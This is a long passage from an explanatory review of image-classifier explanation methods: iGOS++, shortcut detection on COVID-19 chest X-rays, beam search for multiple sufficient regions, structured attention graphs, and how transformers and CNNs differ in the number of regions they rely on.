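In the five-patch example, the best deletion mask broke every sufficient pair without containing a complete one. *iGOS++* (Khorram, Lawson and Li, 2020) describes the same fault in I-GOS on real pictures. Its example is a tiger beetle, an insect with long thin legs. To make the classifier's confidence collapse, a mask needs to cover only a few points that cut the legs into pieces, but those points alone don't show whole legs. With only the top 6% of pixels from the I-GOS heatmap revealed, the classifier's confidence in the right answer was 1.4%. It was 99.2% with the top 6% from the paper's new method, iGOS++.

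High resolution makes the fault worse, probably because a fine mask can cut a leg at a single point, while a coarse one has to cover a whole stretch of it.

### Optimising deletion and insertion together

iGOS++ adds a second requirement, that the marked area must bring the answer back when the classifier sees it alone. The obvious way to do this is to add an insertion term to the I-GOS objective. Khorram and colleagues got better results with two masks, $M_x$ for deletion and $M_y$ for insertion, which they multiply cell by cell to get the final mask $M_{xy}$. As before, $\Phi(M)$ keeps the picture where the mask is 1 and shows the fill image where it is 0. The method minimises

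$$f_c(\Phi(M_x)) - f_c(\Phi(1-M_y)) + f_c(\Phi(M_{xy})) - f_c(\Phi(1-M_{xy})) + \lambda_1\lVert 1-M_{xy}\rVert_1 + \lambda_2\,\mathrm{BTV}(M_{xy})$$

1. The first term is the confidence that remains after the deletion mask has removed its area.
2. The second is the confidence when only the insertion mask's area is visible. It has a minus sign because it should be high.
3. The third and fourth repeat these two tests on the final mask.
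4. The last two penalise size and ragged shapes, as in I-GOS.

The final mask is the product of the two masks, so it is 0 wherever either of them is 0 and marks everything that either one marks. The penalties apply only to the final mask.

The search uses averaged gradients, as I-GOS does, but for the insertion terms it averages them in the opposite direction, from the picture with only the marked area visible towards the full picture.

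The smoothness penalty, bilateral total variation, is also new:

$$\mathrm{BTV}(M) = \sum_u e^{-\nabla I(u)^2/\sigma^2}\,\lVert\nabla M(u)\rVert_\beta^\beta$$

Here $\nabla M(u)$ and $\nabla I(u)$ are the changes in the mask and in the picture at pixel $u$, and $\sigma$ and $\beta$ are settings. This penalty multiplies the ordinary one, which is the same wherever a mask edge falls, by a factor that is 1 where the picture's colour is uniform, 0.37 where it changes by $\sigma$, and 0.02 where it changes by $2\sigma$. A mask edge that follows the beetle's outline therefore adds little to the penalty, while one that cuts across the middle of a leg adds nearly the full amount.

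The five-patch classifier has sufficient regions {A,B}, {A,C} and {D,E}. With on-off masks, no smoothness penalty and a small size penalty, the best deletion mask is still {A,D} or {A,E}, but the extra terms in iGOS++ change the best final mask to {A,B,D} or {A,B,E}. The final mask contains a complete pair, so the classifier can now recognise the bird from the marked patches alone. It also contains half of {D,E} and leaves out C. iGOS++ still returns a single heatmap, which doesn't show that A and B work together or that D needs E.

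### How much it improved

*From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers*, the I-GOS team's retrospective, reports that the insertion score rose from 66% to 73% at 7 by 7 (7 percentage points) and from 59% to 72% at both 28 by 28 and 224 by 224 (13 points). It describes these gains in relative terms, as 10% and more than 21%. The 66% agrees with Qi and colleagues' own result for I-GOS on ResNet50.

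The tables in *iGOS++* show that the deletion score at 7 by 7 got worse, which the retrospective doesn't mention. This is not surprising, since no order of patches in the five-patch example is best on both scores. The insertion gain should also count for less, as I-GOS's deletion results do, because iGOS++ optimises for insertion. But the gain is larger on the finer grids, where broken masks are more of a problem, so it is probably not just an effect of the scoring.

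### The COVID-19 classifier

Khorram and colleagues then tried iGOS++ on a COVID-19 classifier trained on 13,786 chest X-rays. Grad-CAM's heatmaps, on an 8 by 8 grid, highlighted the chest in general, so a doctor would have had no reason to object to them.

Some of the iGOS++ heatmaps, made on a 32 by 32 grid, instead highlighted characters printed on the X-ray, which have nothing to do with the patient's lungs.

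A heatmap alone can't show whether the classifier used the printed characters, so Khorram and colleagues edited the X-rays. When they heavily blurred X-rays of patients with pneumonia, the classifier labeled them "normal". When they then restored the printed text but left the chest blurred, it labeled them "COVID-19". Only the text had changed, so it must have made the difference. The researchers also show X-rays that the classifier got wrong once they had removed the text.

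Finally, they removed the characters from all the pictures. Recall, the share of true cases that a classifier finds, rose from 91.85% to 94.49%, so the classifier missed about a third fewer cases. Precision, the share of positive answers that are right, stayed about the same, although the paper's abstract claims a significant improvement in both. These figures come from validation pictures in the same collection. A test at another hospital would better show whether the classifier had started to rely on the lungs.

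*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020) suggests why printed characters are so informative. Its heatmaps often highlighted the letters that mark the left or right side of the body. The style of these letters differed between the collections of positive and negative X-rays, so a network could use it to infer an image's collection and therefore its label. The lettering style is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data without being part of the disease.

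### Was it the resolution?

The retrospective attributes the discovery largely to the finer heatmap, which is plausible, but the comparison changed the method as well as the grid. Even an 8 by 8 grid has separate cells for a corner of the picture. Coarse cells can hide which letter matters, but they don't by themselves shift the highlighted area from the corner to the chest. Running iGOS++ with an 8 by 8 mask would separate the effect of the method from that of the grid.

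Grad-CAM can find marks in corners. Birchfield trained a network on pictures in which a white square in the corner meant "automobile". In pictures with this mark, Grad-CAM's hottest point fell on the square 100% of the time, compared with 96% for plain gradients. *Deep learning based dual stage model for accurate nasogastric tube positioning* (2025), a study of feeding tubes on chest X-rays, reports that Grad-CAM occasionally highlighted irrelevant text.

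Oddly, Birchfield also found that on pictures without the square, Grad-CAM's hottest point was still in that corner 92% of the time, compared with 56% for plain gradients. Birchfield counts this in Grad-CAM's favour, since it exposes the shortcut even when the trigger is absent. That's fair if the goal is to audit the network, but if the goal is to find out what the network used in a particular picture, the heatmap highlights a corner with nothing in it.

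Grad-CAM did poorly in the most direct test on medical images. Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, trained ResNet50 networks to recognise an enlarged heart on chest X-rays. They added an artificial mark to between 0% and 100% of the positive training images: a hospital tag in the lower left corner, bright vertical lines, or a slanting strip that hid the bottom of the image. They then measured how much of the mark fell within the top 10% of each heatmap's pixels, using only test images in which adding the mark changed the network's prediction. Guided backpropagation also did poorly. SHAP, which measures the effect of covering patches of the image, did extremely well on the tag but poorly on the lines.

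SHAP found the tag despite being a coarse method, so low resolution alone may not explain why Grad-CAM failed. Sun and colleagues attribute SHAP's success to its patches, which are large enough to cover a small tag completely. A coarse method can therefore find a small mark by covering it and measuring how the classifier's output changes. Averaging the gradients loses nothing on ResNet50, so it can't explain Grad-CAM's failure here either.

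Results on real X-rays are closer to Khorram and colleagues' account. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* (2024) compared Grad-CAM with pixel-level gradients on correctly identified COVID-19 cases. Both consistently highlighted the lower lungs and the edges of the heart. The pixel-level maps also highlighted heart monitor wires, breathing tubes and printed annotations. But nobody covered those objects to see whether the network's answer changed, and pixel gradients tend to mark sharp edges, so the finer maps may have highlighted things the network didn't use.

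Even a fine-grained heatmap can reveal a shortcut only if someone looks at the right image. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) trained networks to estimate bone age from X-rays after adding a hospital tag to one age group. Four gradient methods, including integrated gradients but not Grad-CAM, marked the tag when it was in the image. On images without the tag, their heatmaps did not show that the network had learned the shortcut. *RoentMod* (2025) criticizes this way of finding shortcuts because it requires experts to go through large sets of heatmaps by hand.

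### Heat on the chest is weak reassurance

The first Grad-CAM heatmaps in the COVID-19 case looked fine, but a large recent test suggests that looking fine means little. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on X-rays from one American hospital and tested them on 25,554 X-rays from that hospital, Stanford and Hanoi. They measured how strongly each heatmap concentrated on the chest, on a scale where an evenly spread heatmap scores 1.

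For DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, Grad-CAM's median concentration was between 1.55 and 1.67 at every site, for both right and wrong positive answers. Fewer than 3% of these heatmaps scored below 1. The heat was therefore nearly always concentrated on the chest, even though about half to two thirds of the positive answers were wrong.

Chapagai and colleagues tested how well the heatmap's concentration on the chest separated right answers from wrong ones. They used the area under the curve (AUC), which is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing. At the training hospital, the AUC was 0.484 for concentration and 0.646 for the network's confidence margin. In Hanoi, concentration did better, at 0.618, but the margin was still ahead at 0.685. Adding the heatmap measure to an error detector based on confidence raised the AUC by no more than 0.011 at any site. It made the detector worse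 in Hanoi, because wrong answers had slightly more concentrated heatmaps at the training hospital but less concentrated ones in Hanoi.

They attribute part of this to the equivalence described earlier. On DenseNet-121 the heatmap only rearranges the class score, so it gives no independent evidence of whether the score is right.

This study looked for wrong answers, but a classifier can use a shortcut and still answer correctly. One that reads the printed letters may be right most of the time at the hospital that printed them. Some researchers now limit their claims accordingly. *AI-Based Detection of Osteoporosis on Dental Radiographs* (2026) uses Grad-CAM only as a plausibility check and says that it cannot fully exclude shortcut learning.

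### Lungs, letters and more than one route to an answer

The COVID-19 case is good evidence that printed text was sufficient for the classifier's answer in some X-rays, but much weaker evidence that those X-rays had other sufficient regions. When removing the text made the classifier wrong, what remained in the lungs was not enough for the right answer. The text was necessary in those X-rays, so a single heatmap highlighting it would have been a fair summary.

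Sun and colleagues' test has the same limit, because they kept only X-rays in which the printed characters decided the classifier's answer. This leaves out the harder case, where either the heart or the characters alone would be enough for the same answer. In that case, a heatmap could show only the heart and look reassuring, and covering the characters would change nothing. The characters would affect the answer only when they appeared on a healthy patient's X-ray.

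In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) give better evidence that a diagnosis can be made from more than one part of an X-ray. They blacked out parts of chest X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish collection, and tested for five conditions. For all five, DenseNet-121 networks trained on whole X-rays did better with the lungs removed than with only the lungs visible. New networks trained on X-rays with a whole box containing the lungs blacked out still had an AUC of at least 0.85 for effusion (fluid around the lungs) and 0.74 for pneumonia.

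A radiology resident who looked at pictures without the lungs found only 2 of 35 cases. One was an enlarged heart, which is still visible without the lungs. The networks were therefore probably using something that doctors don't. It was also little help on X-rays from an American collection, where the networks trained without the box around the lungs had AUCs between 0.52 and 0.58, barely better than guessing.

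These are averages over many pictures, so they don't show how many individual X-rays have two sufficient regions. But the SHAP heatmaps for enlarged hearts suggest that the two kinds of evidence coexist, since the network used a pacemaker where there was one and also used the heart.

*Explaining COVID-19 and Thoracic Pathology Model Predictions by Identifying Informative Input Features* (2021) uses two methods for this reason. The first finds features that are sufficient for the prediction. Other features may still predict the answer once those are removed, so the second, Inverse IBA, looks for every region that can have predictive information. A finer-grained version of the first method showed that a network used the corners of the image to recognise an enlarged heart.

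Redundant shortcuts also make cleaning the data less certain. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, studied PadChest X-rays from two makes of scanner. Those from one make have an "R" in the corner, and each make can also leave its own pattern of noise across the whole picture. Erasing the letter would leave the noise, which no heatmap could point to because it isn't in any one place. Pedersen and colleagues could not tell whether their network had picked up the letter or the noise, partly because the test set had only four collapsed lungs from the scanner with the "R".

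The iGOS++ team has since written a version that can return several masks. Its code page, *IGOS pp*, lists a 2023 paper by Jiang, Khorram and Li on diverse explanations for object detectors, which are networks that locate objects as well as classify them. The example command on that page is set to produce two masks.

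## Searching ImageNet pictures for every sufficient region

An optimiser that has to return two masks will do so however many sufficient regions the picture has. To count those regions, researchers have to run the classifier on different combinations of visible patches. Shitole and colleagues did this for thousands of ImageNet pictures.

The idea came from the school bus picture, which the classifier recognised both from a small patch alone and with that patch removed. If the classifier had relied on a single area, the insertion and deletion curves should have mirrored each other. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* calls it naive to assume that a classifier must see a particular part of an object.

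If the confidence for the bus picture is still above the 90% bar without the patch, the rest of the picture is also sufficient, so it must contain a minimal sufficient region that doesn't overlap the patch. The two curves don't show where that region is or how small it is, and one picture can't show how often pictures have such a second region.

### How the search works

There are 8.2 billion ways to choose 10 patches out of 49, far too many to test on even one picture. In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole and colleagues use beam search, which grows several regions at once and drops the less promising ones along the way:

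1. Take a heatmap of the picture and average it over each of the 49 patches.
2. Start $w$ regions, each containing one of the $w$ hottest patches. The number $w$ is the beam width, and the researchers used widths from 3 to 15.
3. Make 15 candidates from each region by adding, in turn, each of the 15 hottest patches that it doesn't already contain.
4. Run the classifier on every candidate, with the rest of the picture black.
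5. Keep the $w$ different candidates with the highest confidence in the class.
6. Repeat from step 3 until the regions reach 90% of the confidence for the whole picture.

With a width of 15, the search tests 225 candidates per round, so growing regions of ten patches takes about 2,000 runs of the classifier, compared with about 400 for a width of 3. The visible patches have soft, slightly rounded edges because a network could respond to sharp corners as if they were features of an object.

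The five-patch classifier shows why the width matters. Its sufficient regions are {A,B}, {A,C} and {D,E}, with confidences of 0.998, 0.993 and 0.953, and every other pair gets 0.047. Suppose the width is 2 and the heatmap is hottest on A and D, like one of the ideal deletion masks. The first round tests every pair that includes A or D, which covers all three sufficient regions. But the search keeps only the best two, {A,B} and {A,C}, which share a patch, and drops {D,E} even though it also passes the test. With a width of 3, the search would keep all three.

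Growing a region patch by patch can also leave an unnecessary patch in it. If patches A and B are sufficient together, a region that grows from D to {B,D} to {A,B,D} passes the test even though it doesn't need D. The paper requires the final regions to be minimal, but it doesn't describe a step that checks whether part of a region would pass on its own.

For comparison, Shitole and colleagues ran a restricted exhaustive search, which tests every combination of up to nine of the ten hottest patches, 1,022 in all. This search can't miss a small region inside those ten patches, but it never tests the other 39.

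Beam search also depends on its starting heatmap, though less strongly. The paper doesn't name the method behind this heatmap, but it mentions "perturbation maps", which suggests a mask method like I-GOS. The search only grows regions, so each one contains the patch it started from. With a width of 3, every region it finds must contain one of the three hottest patches, and with a width of 15, one of the fifteen hottest. It can't find a second sufficient region that lies entirely in the colder part of the heatmap, so it probably undercounts the regions that a reader of the heatmap would most want to know about.

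### Ten patches: 80% against 50%

On VGG-Net, beam search found a sufficient region of ten patches or fewer (about 20% of the picture) in about 80% of pictures. In the rest, the smallest region it found had 11 to 49 patches. Every beam width did about equally well on this measure, so the narrowest search, which took about 400 runs, was enough.

Grad-CAM and I-GOS reached the same confidence threshold with ten patches in only about 50% of pictures. The natural way to test a heatmap is to reveal its patches from hottest to coolest until the confidence passes the threshold. This tests only one region of each size, while the search can test hundreds.

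The 80% figure is well supported, at least for this classifier and this fill image. Each region passed when tested on the classifier, so it doesn't matter how the search found it, and a better search could only raise the figure. Filling with a heavy blur instead of black also raised it, which Shitole and colleagues attribute to the false edges that black patches create.

The gap between 80% and 50% is less informative, because the search optimises for the test used in the comparison. Grad-CAM optimises nothing, and I-GOS looks for parts of the image whose removal destroys the answer, and those parts need not contain a sufficient region. In the five-patch example, an I-GOS heatmap might rank the patches A, D, B, C, E. Revealing them in that order takes three patches to reach the bar, although two are enough. The heatmap mixes patches from two regions but misses nothing important.

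The comparison would have been fairer if it had dropped patches that the confidence doesn't depend on from the heatmaps' regions, which would reduce {A,D,B} to {A,B}. Including iGOS++, which already existed and also optimises for insertion, would have made it fairer too. Without these changes, it's hard to tell how much of the gap arises because the heatmaps miss the evidence and how much because they include extra patches.

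The search also starts from a heatmap, so it builds on the heatmap method. It uses the heatmap as a rough guide to where to look, then tests combinations, which the heatmap method doesn't do.

The search's advantage probably also depends on the coarse grid. The team's retrospective recommends search only at very low resolution, where it avoids the poor local optima that gradient-based optimisation gets stuck in. I-GOS can easily use a 28 by 28 grid, but on that grid a region covering 20% of the picture has about 157 cells. A beam search of width 15 that adds one cell at a time would need about 35,000 classifier runs to build a region that size, and it would still add only cells near the top of the heatmap.

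The search is slow even on the 7 by 7 grid. Shitole and colleagues timed each method on 100 ImageNet pictures with one Nvidia V100 graphics card.

| Method | Seconds to find the explanation | Seconds including the display |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 3.10 | 3.66 |
| I-GOS | 4.96 | 5.44 |
| Restricted exhaustive search | 9.73 | 12.40 |
| Beam search, width 3 | 11.34 | 19.97 |
| Beam search, width 5 | 14.64 | 21.44 |
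| Beam search, width 10 | 20.65 | 28.39 |
| Beam search, width 15 | 27.81 | 38.12 |

Search times at width 15 varied widely, with a standard deviation of 25 seconds compared with 0.2 seconds for I-GOS, probably because a picture that needs 30 patches takes many more rounds than one that needs 3. Grad-CAM's 3.1 seconds is surprisingly long for one forward pass and part of a backward pass. Qi and colleagues had measured less than a second on an older card, so the newer figure may include fixed overhead, such as the time taken to load the network.

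Beam search was slightly worse at finding small regions on ResNet-50 than on VGG-Net. Shitole and colleagues suspect the heatmaps that guide the search are the cause. If so, the difference reflects those heatmaps more than the networks.

### How many regions a picture has

The paper's title is based on a different result, the number of separate regions per picture. Shitole and colleagues counted regions in two ways, once requiring that they share no patches and once letting any two share at most one. The last column below comes from their table of the percentages of pictures with one, two, three, four or five regions, and the two columns before it come from their table of averages.

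| Search | Patches two regions may share | Mean number of regions | Most common number | Pictures with exactly one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted | 0 | 1.56 | 1 | 87% |
| Beam, width 3 | 0 | 1.72 | 1 | 84% |
| Beam, width 15 | 0 | 1.87 | 2 | 79% |
| Restricted | 1 | 3.16 | 1 | 79% |
| Beam, width 3 | 1 | 4.18 | 2 | 65% |
| Beam, width 15 | 1 | 4.51 | 3 | 59% |

The two tables can't describe the same count. If 79% of pictures have exactly one region, the most common number is one, but the table of averages gives it as two. With one shared patch, that table gives it as three, although 59% of pictures have exactly one region.

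The means don't match the percentages either. For the widest beam with no shared patches, 79% of pictures have one region, 15% have two, 2% have three and 1% have four. These pictures contribute 1.19 to the mean, so the other 3% would have to average about 23 separate regions each to reach the reported mean of 1.87. The variance would then be more than 13, but the paper reports 1.01.

The averages also can't come only from pictures that have several regions, because their mean would then be at least 2. The odd modes are not a simple misprint either, because they appear again in the appendix, along with a comment on how much they differ between VGG-Net and ResNet-50.

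The researchers also seem to have counted regions differently from how they describe the search. A beam of width 3 should return at most three regions, but with one shared patch the search averages 4.18, and even the table of percentages lists 3% of pictures with four regions and 2% with five.

The published abstract of *One Explanation is Not Enough* refers only to "many images". The paper's conclusion uses the averages, rounded up to 2 and 5 regions per picture. The paper links to public code, which viv92 posted as *structured-attention-graphs*. The code's README describes files that run the search, choose a varied set of regions and build the display for a picture, but no file that counts regions over a whole dataset.

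However, Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023) ran the code on 3,923 ImageNet pictures to compare it with their own tool in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*. Using VGG19, the 90% test and no shared patches, the code found exactly one region in 83% of pictures and more than one in 17%, with an average of 1.25. These results agree well with the table of percentages but not with a mean of 1.87.

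The number of regions found depends heavily on the confidence threshold. When Chockler and colleagues accepted any region with at least 40% of the whole picture's confidence, 37% of pictures had more than one region. When they lowered the threshold to 10%, the share rose to 61%, but one region per picture was still the most common result.

According to the original team's later retrospective, about 30% of pictures have more than one region if two regions may share a patch. This also fits the table of percentages, in which 16% of pictures have two regions, 8% have three, 5% have four and 2% have five, for a total of 31%.

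Even 31% may be slightly low, because the table leaves out the 10% of pictures that have either no region or more than five. Pictures with no region would also be missing from the count that allows no shared patches, which leaves out only 3%. So roughly 7% of pictures probably have six or more regions that share at most one patch with each other, which would put the proportion with more than one region closer to 38%.

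The retrospective also says the team searched 5,000 ImageNet pictures, whereas the paper says 50,000. At the published speeds, running the four beam widths on 50,000 pictures would take one graphics card about six weeks, compared with about four days for 5,000. Either is possible with enough cards. For the 80% result, a random sample of 5,000 has a margin of error of only about one percentage point, so a smaller sample can't explain the conflict between the tables.

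Shitole and colleagues report a lower mean number of regions for ResNet-50 than for VGG-Net at every setting, for example 1.73 against 1.87 with the widest beam and no shared patches, but these averages are doubtful. When Chockler and colleagues ran the code on ResNet50, also on 3,923 pictures, it found more than one region in 30% of them, clearly more than on VGG19. These counts are not good enough to establish how the networks differ.

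The percentages are therefore safer to rely on, and they support a more modest claim than the paper's conclusion. On VGG-Net, the search finds two or more entirely separate regions in a bit under a fifth of pictures, and two or more nearly separate ones in about a third. That's still too many to dismiss as oddities. In most pictures, though, any two regions the search finds share patches, so a heatmap's main difficulty is more likely to be ranking the right patches first than leaving out a whole second region.

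Chockler and colleagues also object that the search doesn't check whether the original class is still the top answer for a region. It only checks that the confidence in that class reaches the bar, which is 90% of the confidence for the whole picture. If the whole picture has a confidence of 0.4, a region passes with 0.36, even if the classifier gives another class 0.5. This can only happen when the confidence for the whole picture is below about 0.56, since 90% of anything higher is more than a half. In their ImageNet run on ResNet50, the original class was the top answer for 94% of the regions, so the problem is too rare to account for most of the alternatives.

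They also object that a rigid grid can miss some regions. A coarse patch that contains part of an object also contains some of its surroundings, and a viewer can't tell from the region alone which of the two the classifier used. In a separate test on a photograph of a partly hidden bus, the code failed to find a region made of disconnected pieces, and the region it returned included a man's shoulder.

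### Showing the regions as a graph

A search can return dozens of regions that differ by a single patch. Showing all of them would be confusing, and adding them up into one heatmap would hide which patches belong together. Shitole and colleagues designed the structured attention graph to avoid both problems. This diagram contains small copies of the picture, each with only some patches visible and labelled with the classifier's confidence.

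The top row contains three sufficient regions, chosen one at a time to overlap as little as possible. Each step adds the region whose largest overlap with any region already in the set is smallest. If the set for the five-patch classifier already contains {A,B}, the next choice is {D,E}, which shares no patches with {A,B}, rather than {A,C}, which shares A.

Arrows connect each region to all the versions of it with one patch missing, which are shown below it. The versions with two patches missing are below those, and so on. The graph stops at any version with a confidence under 40%. Without this cut-off, a region of ten patches would produce a graph of 1,023 pictures.

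For the five-patch classifier, the top row would contain {A,B} at 0.998, {A,C} at 0.993 and {D,E} at 0.953. The row below would contain the five single patches, each at 0.047, with arrows to A from {A,B} and {A,C}. These rows would show that no patch is enough alone, that A works with either B or C, and that D needs E.

The graphs can also help explain wrong answers. VGG-Net classified a photograph of a seashore as "shopping cart" because a fence along the coast looks like one. The graph shows that the fence and its reflection together gave "shopping cart" more than 83% confidence, while the fence alone gave it 52% and the reflection alone was not enough. A heatmap could mark both areas, but it couldn't show that the reflection counted as further evidence for the cart only alongside the fence.

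However, the fixed number of regions in the top row can mislead readers. By the paper's percentages, about 75% of pictures have only one or two regions that share at most one patch with each other. So in most graphs with three regions at the top, at least two of those regions must share two or more patches. These overlapping regions are variations on the same evidence, but the graph shows them as prominently as regions with little or no overlap. Readers have to compare the visible patches to tell the difference.

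In the researchers' user study, people who used the graphs predicted the classifier's behaviour better than those who had heatmaps, but they took longer to answer.

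## How the number of sufficient regions depends on the network

Shitole and colleagues took their counts mainly from VGG-Net, a convolutional network from 2014. Later classifiers have other designs and training methods. In *Examining the Difference Among Transformers and CNNs with Explanation Methods*, Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022) tested whether the number of sufficient regions also differs. They compared 13 networks on 5,000 ImageNet pictures, using beam search with a width of 5 on the same grid of 49 patches. Except where noted, the figures here come from the paper's 2024 revision, which filled the hidden patches with a heavy blur.

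The table gives five of the 13 networks. Two of these are transformers, and one of them, LeViT-256, was trained partly to match the predictions of a convolutional network, a method called distillation.

| Network | Kind | Mean number of regions | Mean patches per region |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | older convolutional | 6.93 | 7.17 |
| ResNet-50 | older convolutional | 6.76 | 7.28 |
| ConvNeXt-T | newer convolutional | 10.28 | 6.14 |
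| Swin-T | transformer | 8.90 | 8.01 |
| LeViT-256 | distilled transformer | 12.59 | 5.50 |

### Why these counts are so high

Jiang and colleagues found an average of 6.93 sufficient regions per picture on VGG19, including regions that overlap a good deal. Chockler and colleagues found only one in most pictures on the same network, but they counted only regions with no patches in common.

The overlap rule can greatly change the count. If a picture has eight equally useful patches and any four of them are enough, it has 70 minimal sufficient regions. If no two counted regions may share more than half their patches, the count is at most 14. It falls to at most 2 if they may not share more than one patch.

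According to an appendix in the revision, some of its counts allow 50% overlap. If the main counts do too, that would explain why they are about half as high as in the paper's first version. With a grey fill, ResNet-50 averaged 13.52 regions in the 2022 version and 6.62 in the revision.

These averages therefore don't measure how many separate regions each network has. Chockler and colleagues found several separate regions clearly more often on ResNet-50 than on VGG19, yet the two networks have almost the same average in the table. LeViT-256 may not have nearly twice as many separate regions as ResNet-50, but it probably has more, because its regions are smaller and leave more of the picture free for others.

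### Disjunctive and compositional networks

Jiang and colleagues use the counts to distinguish two ways that networks classify a partly hidden object. A disjunctive network can classify the object from any one of several small regions, while a compositional network adds up evidence from many parts, so its confidence falls gradually as parts are hidden.

Two hypothetical classifiers illustrate the difference on an image with four patches, A, B, C and D. The disjunctive classifier requires either A and B or C and D to be visible. The compositional classifier's output depends only on how many patches are visible.

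| Visible patches | Disjunctive | Compositional |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| A, B, C | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| A, B | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| A, C | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| A | 0.05 | 0.30 |

Both classifiers still predict the correct class when one patch is hidden. Hiding B and D makes the disjunctive classifier fail but only lowers the other's confidence. As in the earlier examples, the same heatmap would fit both classifiers. Here it has equal heat on all four patches.

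Counting subsets distinguishes the disjunctive classifier from the compositional one. Jiang and colleagues start from each minimal sufficient region and remove one patch at a time, stopping when the confidence drops below half its value for the whole image. The disjunctive classifier has two minimal regions, {A,B} and {C,D}, and no single patch from either reaches half. The compositional classifier has one minimal region, made up of all four patches, and ten of its subsets (four triples and six pairs) reach half.

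On real networks, the average numbers of subsets were as follows.

| Network | At least 80% of full confidence, blur | At least 50%, blur | At least 50%, grey |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 54 | 297 | 234 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 980 | 5,360 | 769 |
| Swin-T | 222 | 7,268 | 1,374 |
| LeViT-256 | 55 | 254 | 235 |

LeViT-256 fits the disjunctive description, with many small regions and few strong subsets. Swin-T fits the compositional one. ResNet-50 has few regions and few strong subsets, which suggests that it depends more on fixed combinations of patches. Jiang and colleagues group ConvNeXt-T with the compositional networks, but it also has more and smaller regions than Swin-T, so a network can show both behaviours.

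The size of these differences is harder to interpret. A region of eight patches has only 254 smaller subsets, so nine such regions have about 2,300, far fewer than Swin-T's average of 7,268. A single region of 13 patches has 8,190. A minority of pictures with very large regions may account for most of the average, unless the method counts some subsets more than once. The proportion of subsets that keep half the confidence would have been a fairer comparison, since it doesn't automatically grow with the size of the region.

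The differences between networks persisted when Jiang and colleagues trained several of them three times each from different random starting points. Swin-T averaged 6,349 subsets above half confidence, with a standard deviation of 488 between runs. A ResNet-50 trained with a newer recipe averaged 214, with a standard deviation of 68. On one Nvidia V100 graphics card, finding all the subsets for one picture took 765 seconds for Swin-T and 30 for ResNet-50.

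### Training changes the count too

The first version of Jiang and colleagues' paper explained the two behaviours by how a transformer combines patches. It linked disjunctive behaviour to global attention, in which every patch can draw directly on every other patch, and compositional behaviour to local attention, in which a patch first draws only on its neighbours, as in Swin-T.

The revision undermines this explanation. DeiT-S is a transformer with global attention, and it comes in versions with and without distillation.

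| Network | Mean number of regions | Mean patches per region | Subsets with at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | 7.72 | 8.01 | 3,731 |
| DeiT-S, distilled | 10.55 | 5.72 | 432 |

Without distillation, DeiT-S behaves much like Swin-T, so global attention alone doesn't make a network disjunctive. Distillation from a convolutional network cut its subset count by almost 90% and gave it more, smaller regions. The first version classed the undistilled DeiT-S as disjunctive, with only 307 subsets. That count used a grey fill and the newer one used a blur, so whether this network counts as disjunctive may depend on the fill.

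The number of sufficient regions can differ even between two versions of ResNet-50. The version trained with the newer training recipe had an average of 9.10 regions, with an average size of 5.99 patches, while the older version had 6.76 regions averaging 7.28 patches.

Jiang and colleagues also studied normalisation, the step that rescales a layer's responses to keep them in a stable range. Batch normalisation rescales each channel separately, using averages over many training pictures. Layer normalisation rescales all the channels of a single picture together, and group normalisation does this for groups of channels. They retrained versions of ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T with smaller receptive fields (the area each unit takes input from), using each kind of normalisation. Batch normalisation made the networks less compositional, while layer and group normalisation made them more so.

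A few channels dominated the last block's responses much more strongly with batch normalisation, which may help explain the difference. If a few channels can determine the prediction, a few patches that activate them may be enough to produce it. With layer normalisation, all the channels share one scale, which may stop any one of them from dominating.

Insertion scores from iGOS++ heatmaps support the same conclusion. Jiang and colleagues rescaled these scores so that 0 is the network's confidence on a fully blurred picture and 1 is its confidence on the full picture. A score above 1 means that the network was on average more confident while parts of the picture were still blurred than on the full picture. ConvNeXt-T scored 1.24 with batch normalisation, 0.95 with layer normalisation and 0.97 with group normalisation. Swin-T scored 1.11, 0.94 and 0.95, in the same order. The batch-normalised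 networks were slightly less accurate than the others, so better classification doesn't explain their higher scores.

The amount a single heatmap leaves out should therefore vary between networks, and even between training recipes for one network. On a disjunctive network, a heatmap that marks one small region may miss several others that would also be sufficient. On a picture of a school bus, the distilled DeiT-S had 50 sufficient regions, while the other networks had between 3 and 19. One number per patch describes a compositional network better, because each patch adds something regardless of which others are visible. The omissions that Shitole and colleagues found on VGG-Net are a poor estimate for either kind of network, though the subset counts don't directly measure what Grad-CAM or I-GOS would miss.

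### Does one network's evidence work for another?

Two networks can have the same number of sufficient regions in different places. To compare their locations, Jiang and colleagues made an iGOS++ heatmap with one network and measured the heatmap's insertion score on another, which they call cross-testing.

VGG19's heatmaps scored 0.94 on VGG19, 0.88 on ResNet-50 and 0.82 on both ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T. ConvNeXt-T's heatmaps scored 0.95 on ConvNeXt-T but only 0.65 on VGG19. The areas that are enough for ConvNeXt-T are often not enough for VGG19, while VGG19's areas work better on ConvNeXt-T. Part of the drop in score between networks comes from chance differences in training. When Jiang and colleagues exchanged heatmaps between copies of Swin-T trained from different starting points, the average score was 0.87.

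A low score can also mean that the second network uses the same features but handles partly hidden images poorly. This could explain why VGG19 and ResNet-50 gave the lowest scores to most of the other networks' heatmaps.

Trędowicz and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in July 2026 with SEAMS, their mask method. It works as follows:

1. Record the network's output for the full picture. This can be the confidence in one class or an internal summary of the picture.
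2. Give every pixel a positive weight $u$ and turn the weights into a mask, using an adjustable budget $\alpha$:

$$M = \mathrm{clip}\left(\alpha\,\frac{u}{\mathrm{mean}(u)},\,0,\,1\right)$$

3. Keep the pixels where the mask is 1. Replace the others with a mixture of a heavy blur and a strongly distorted copy of the same picture.
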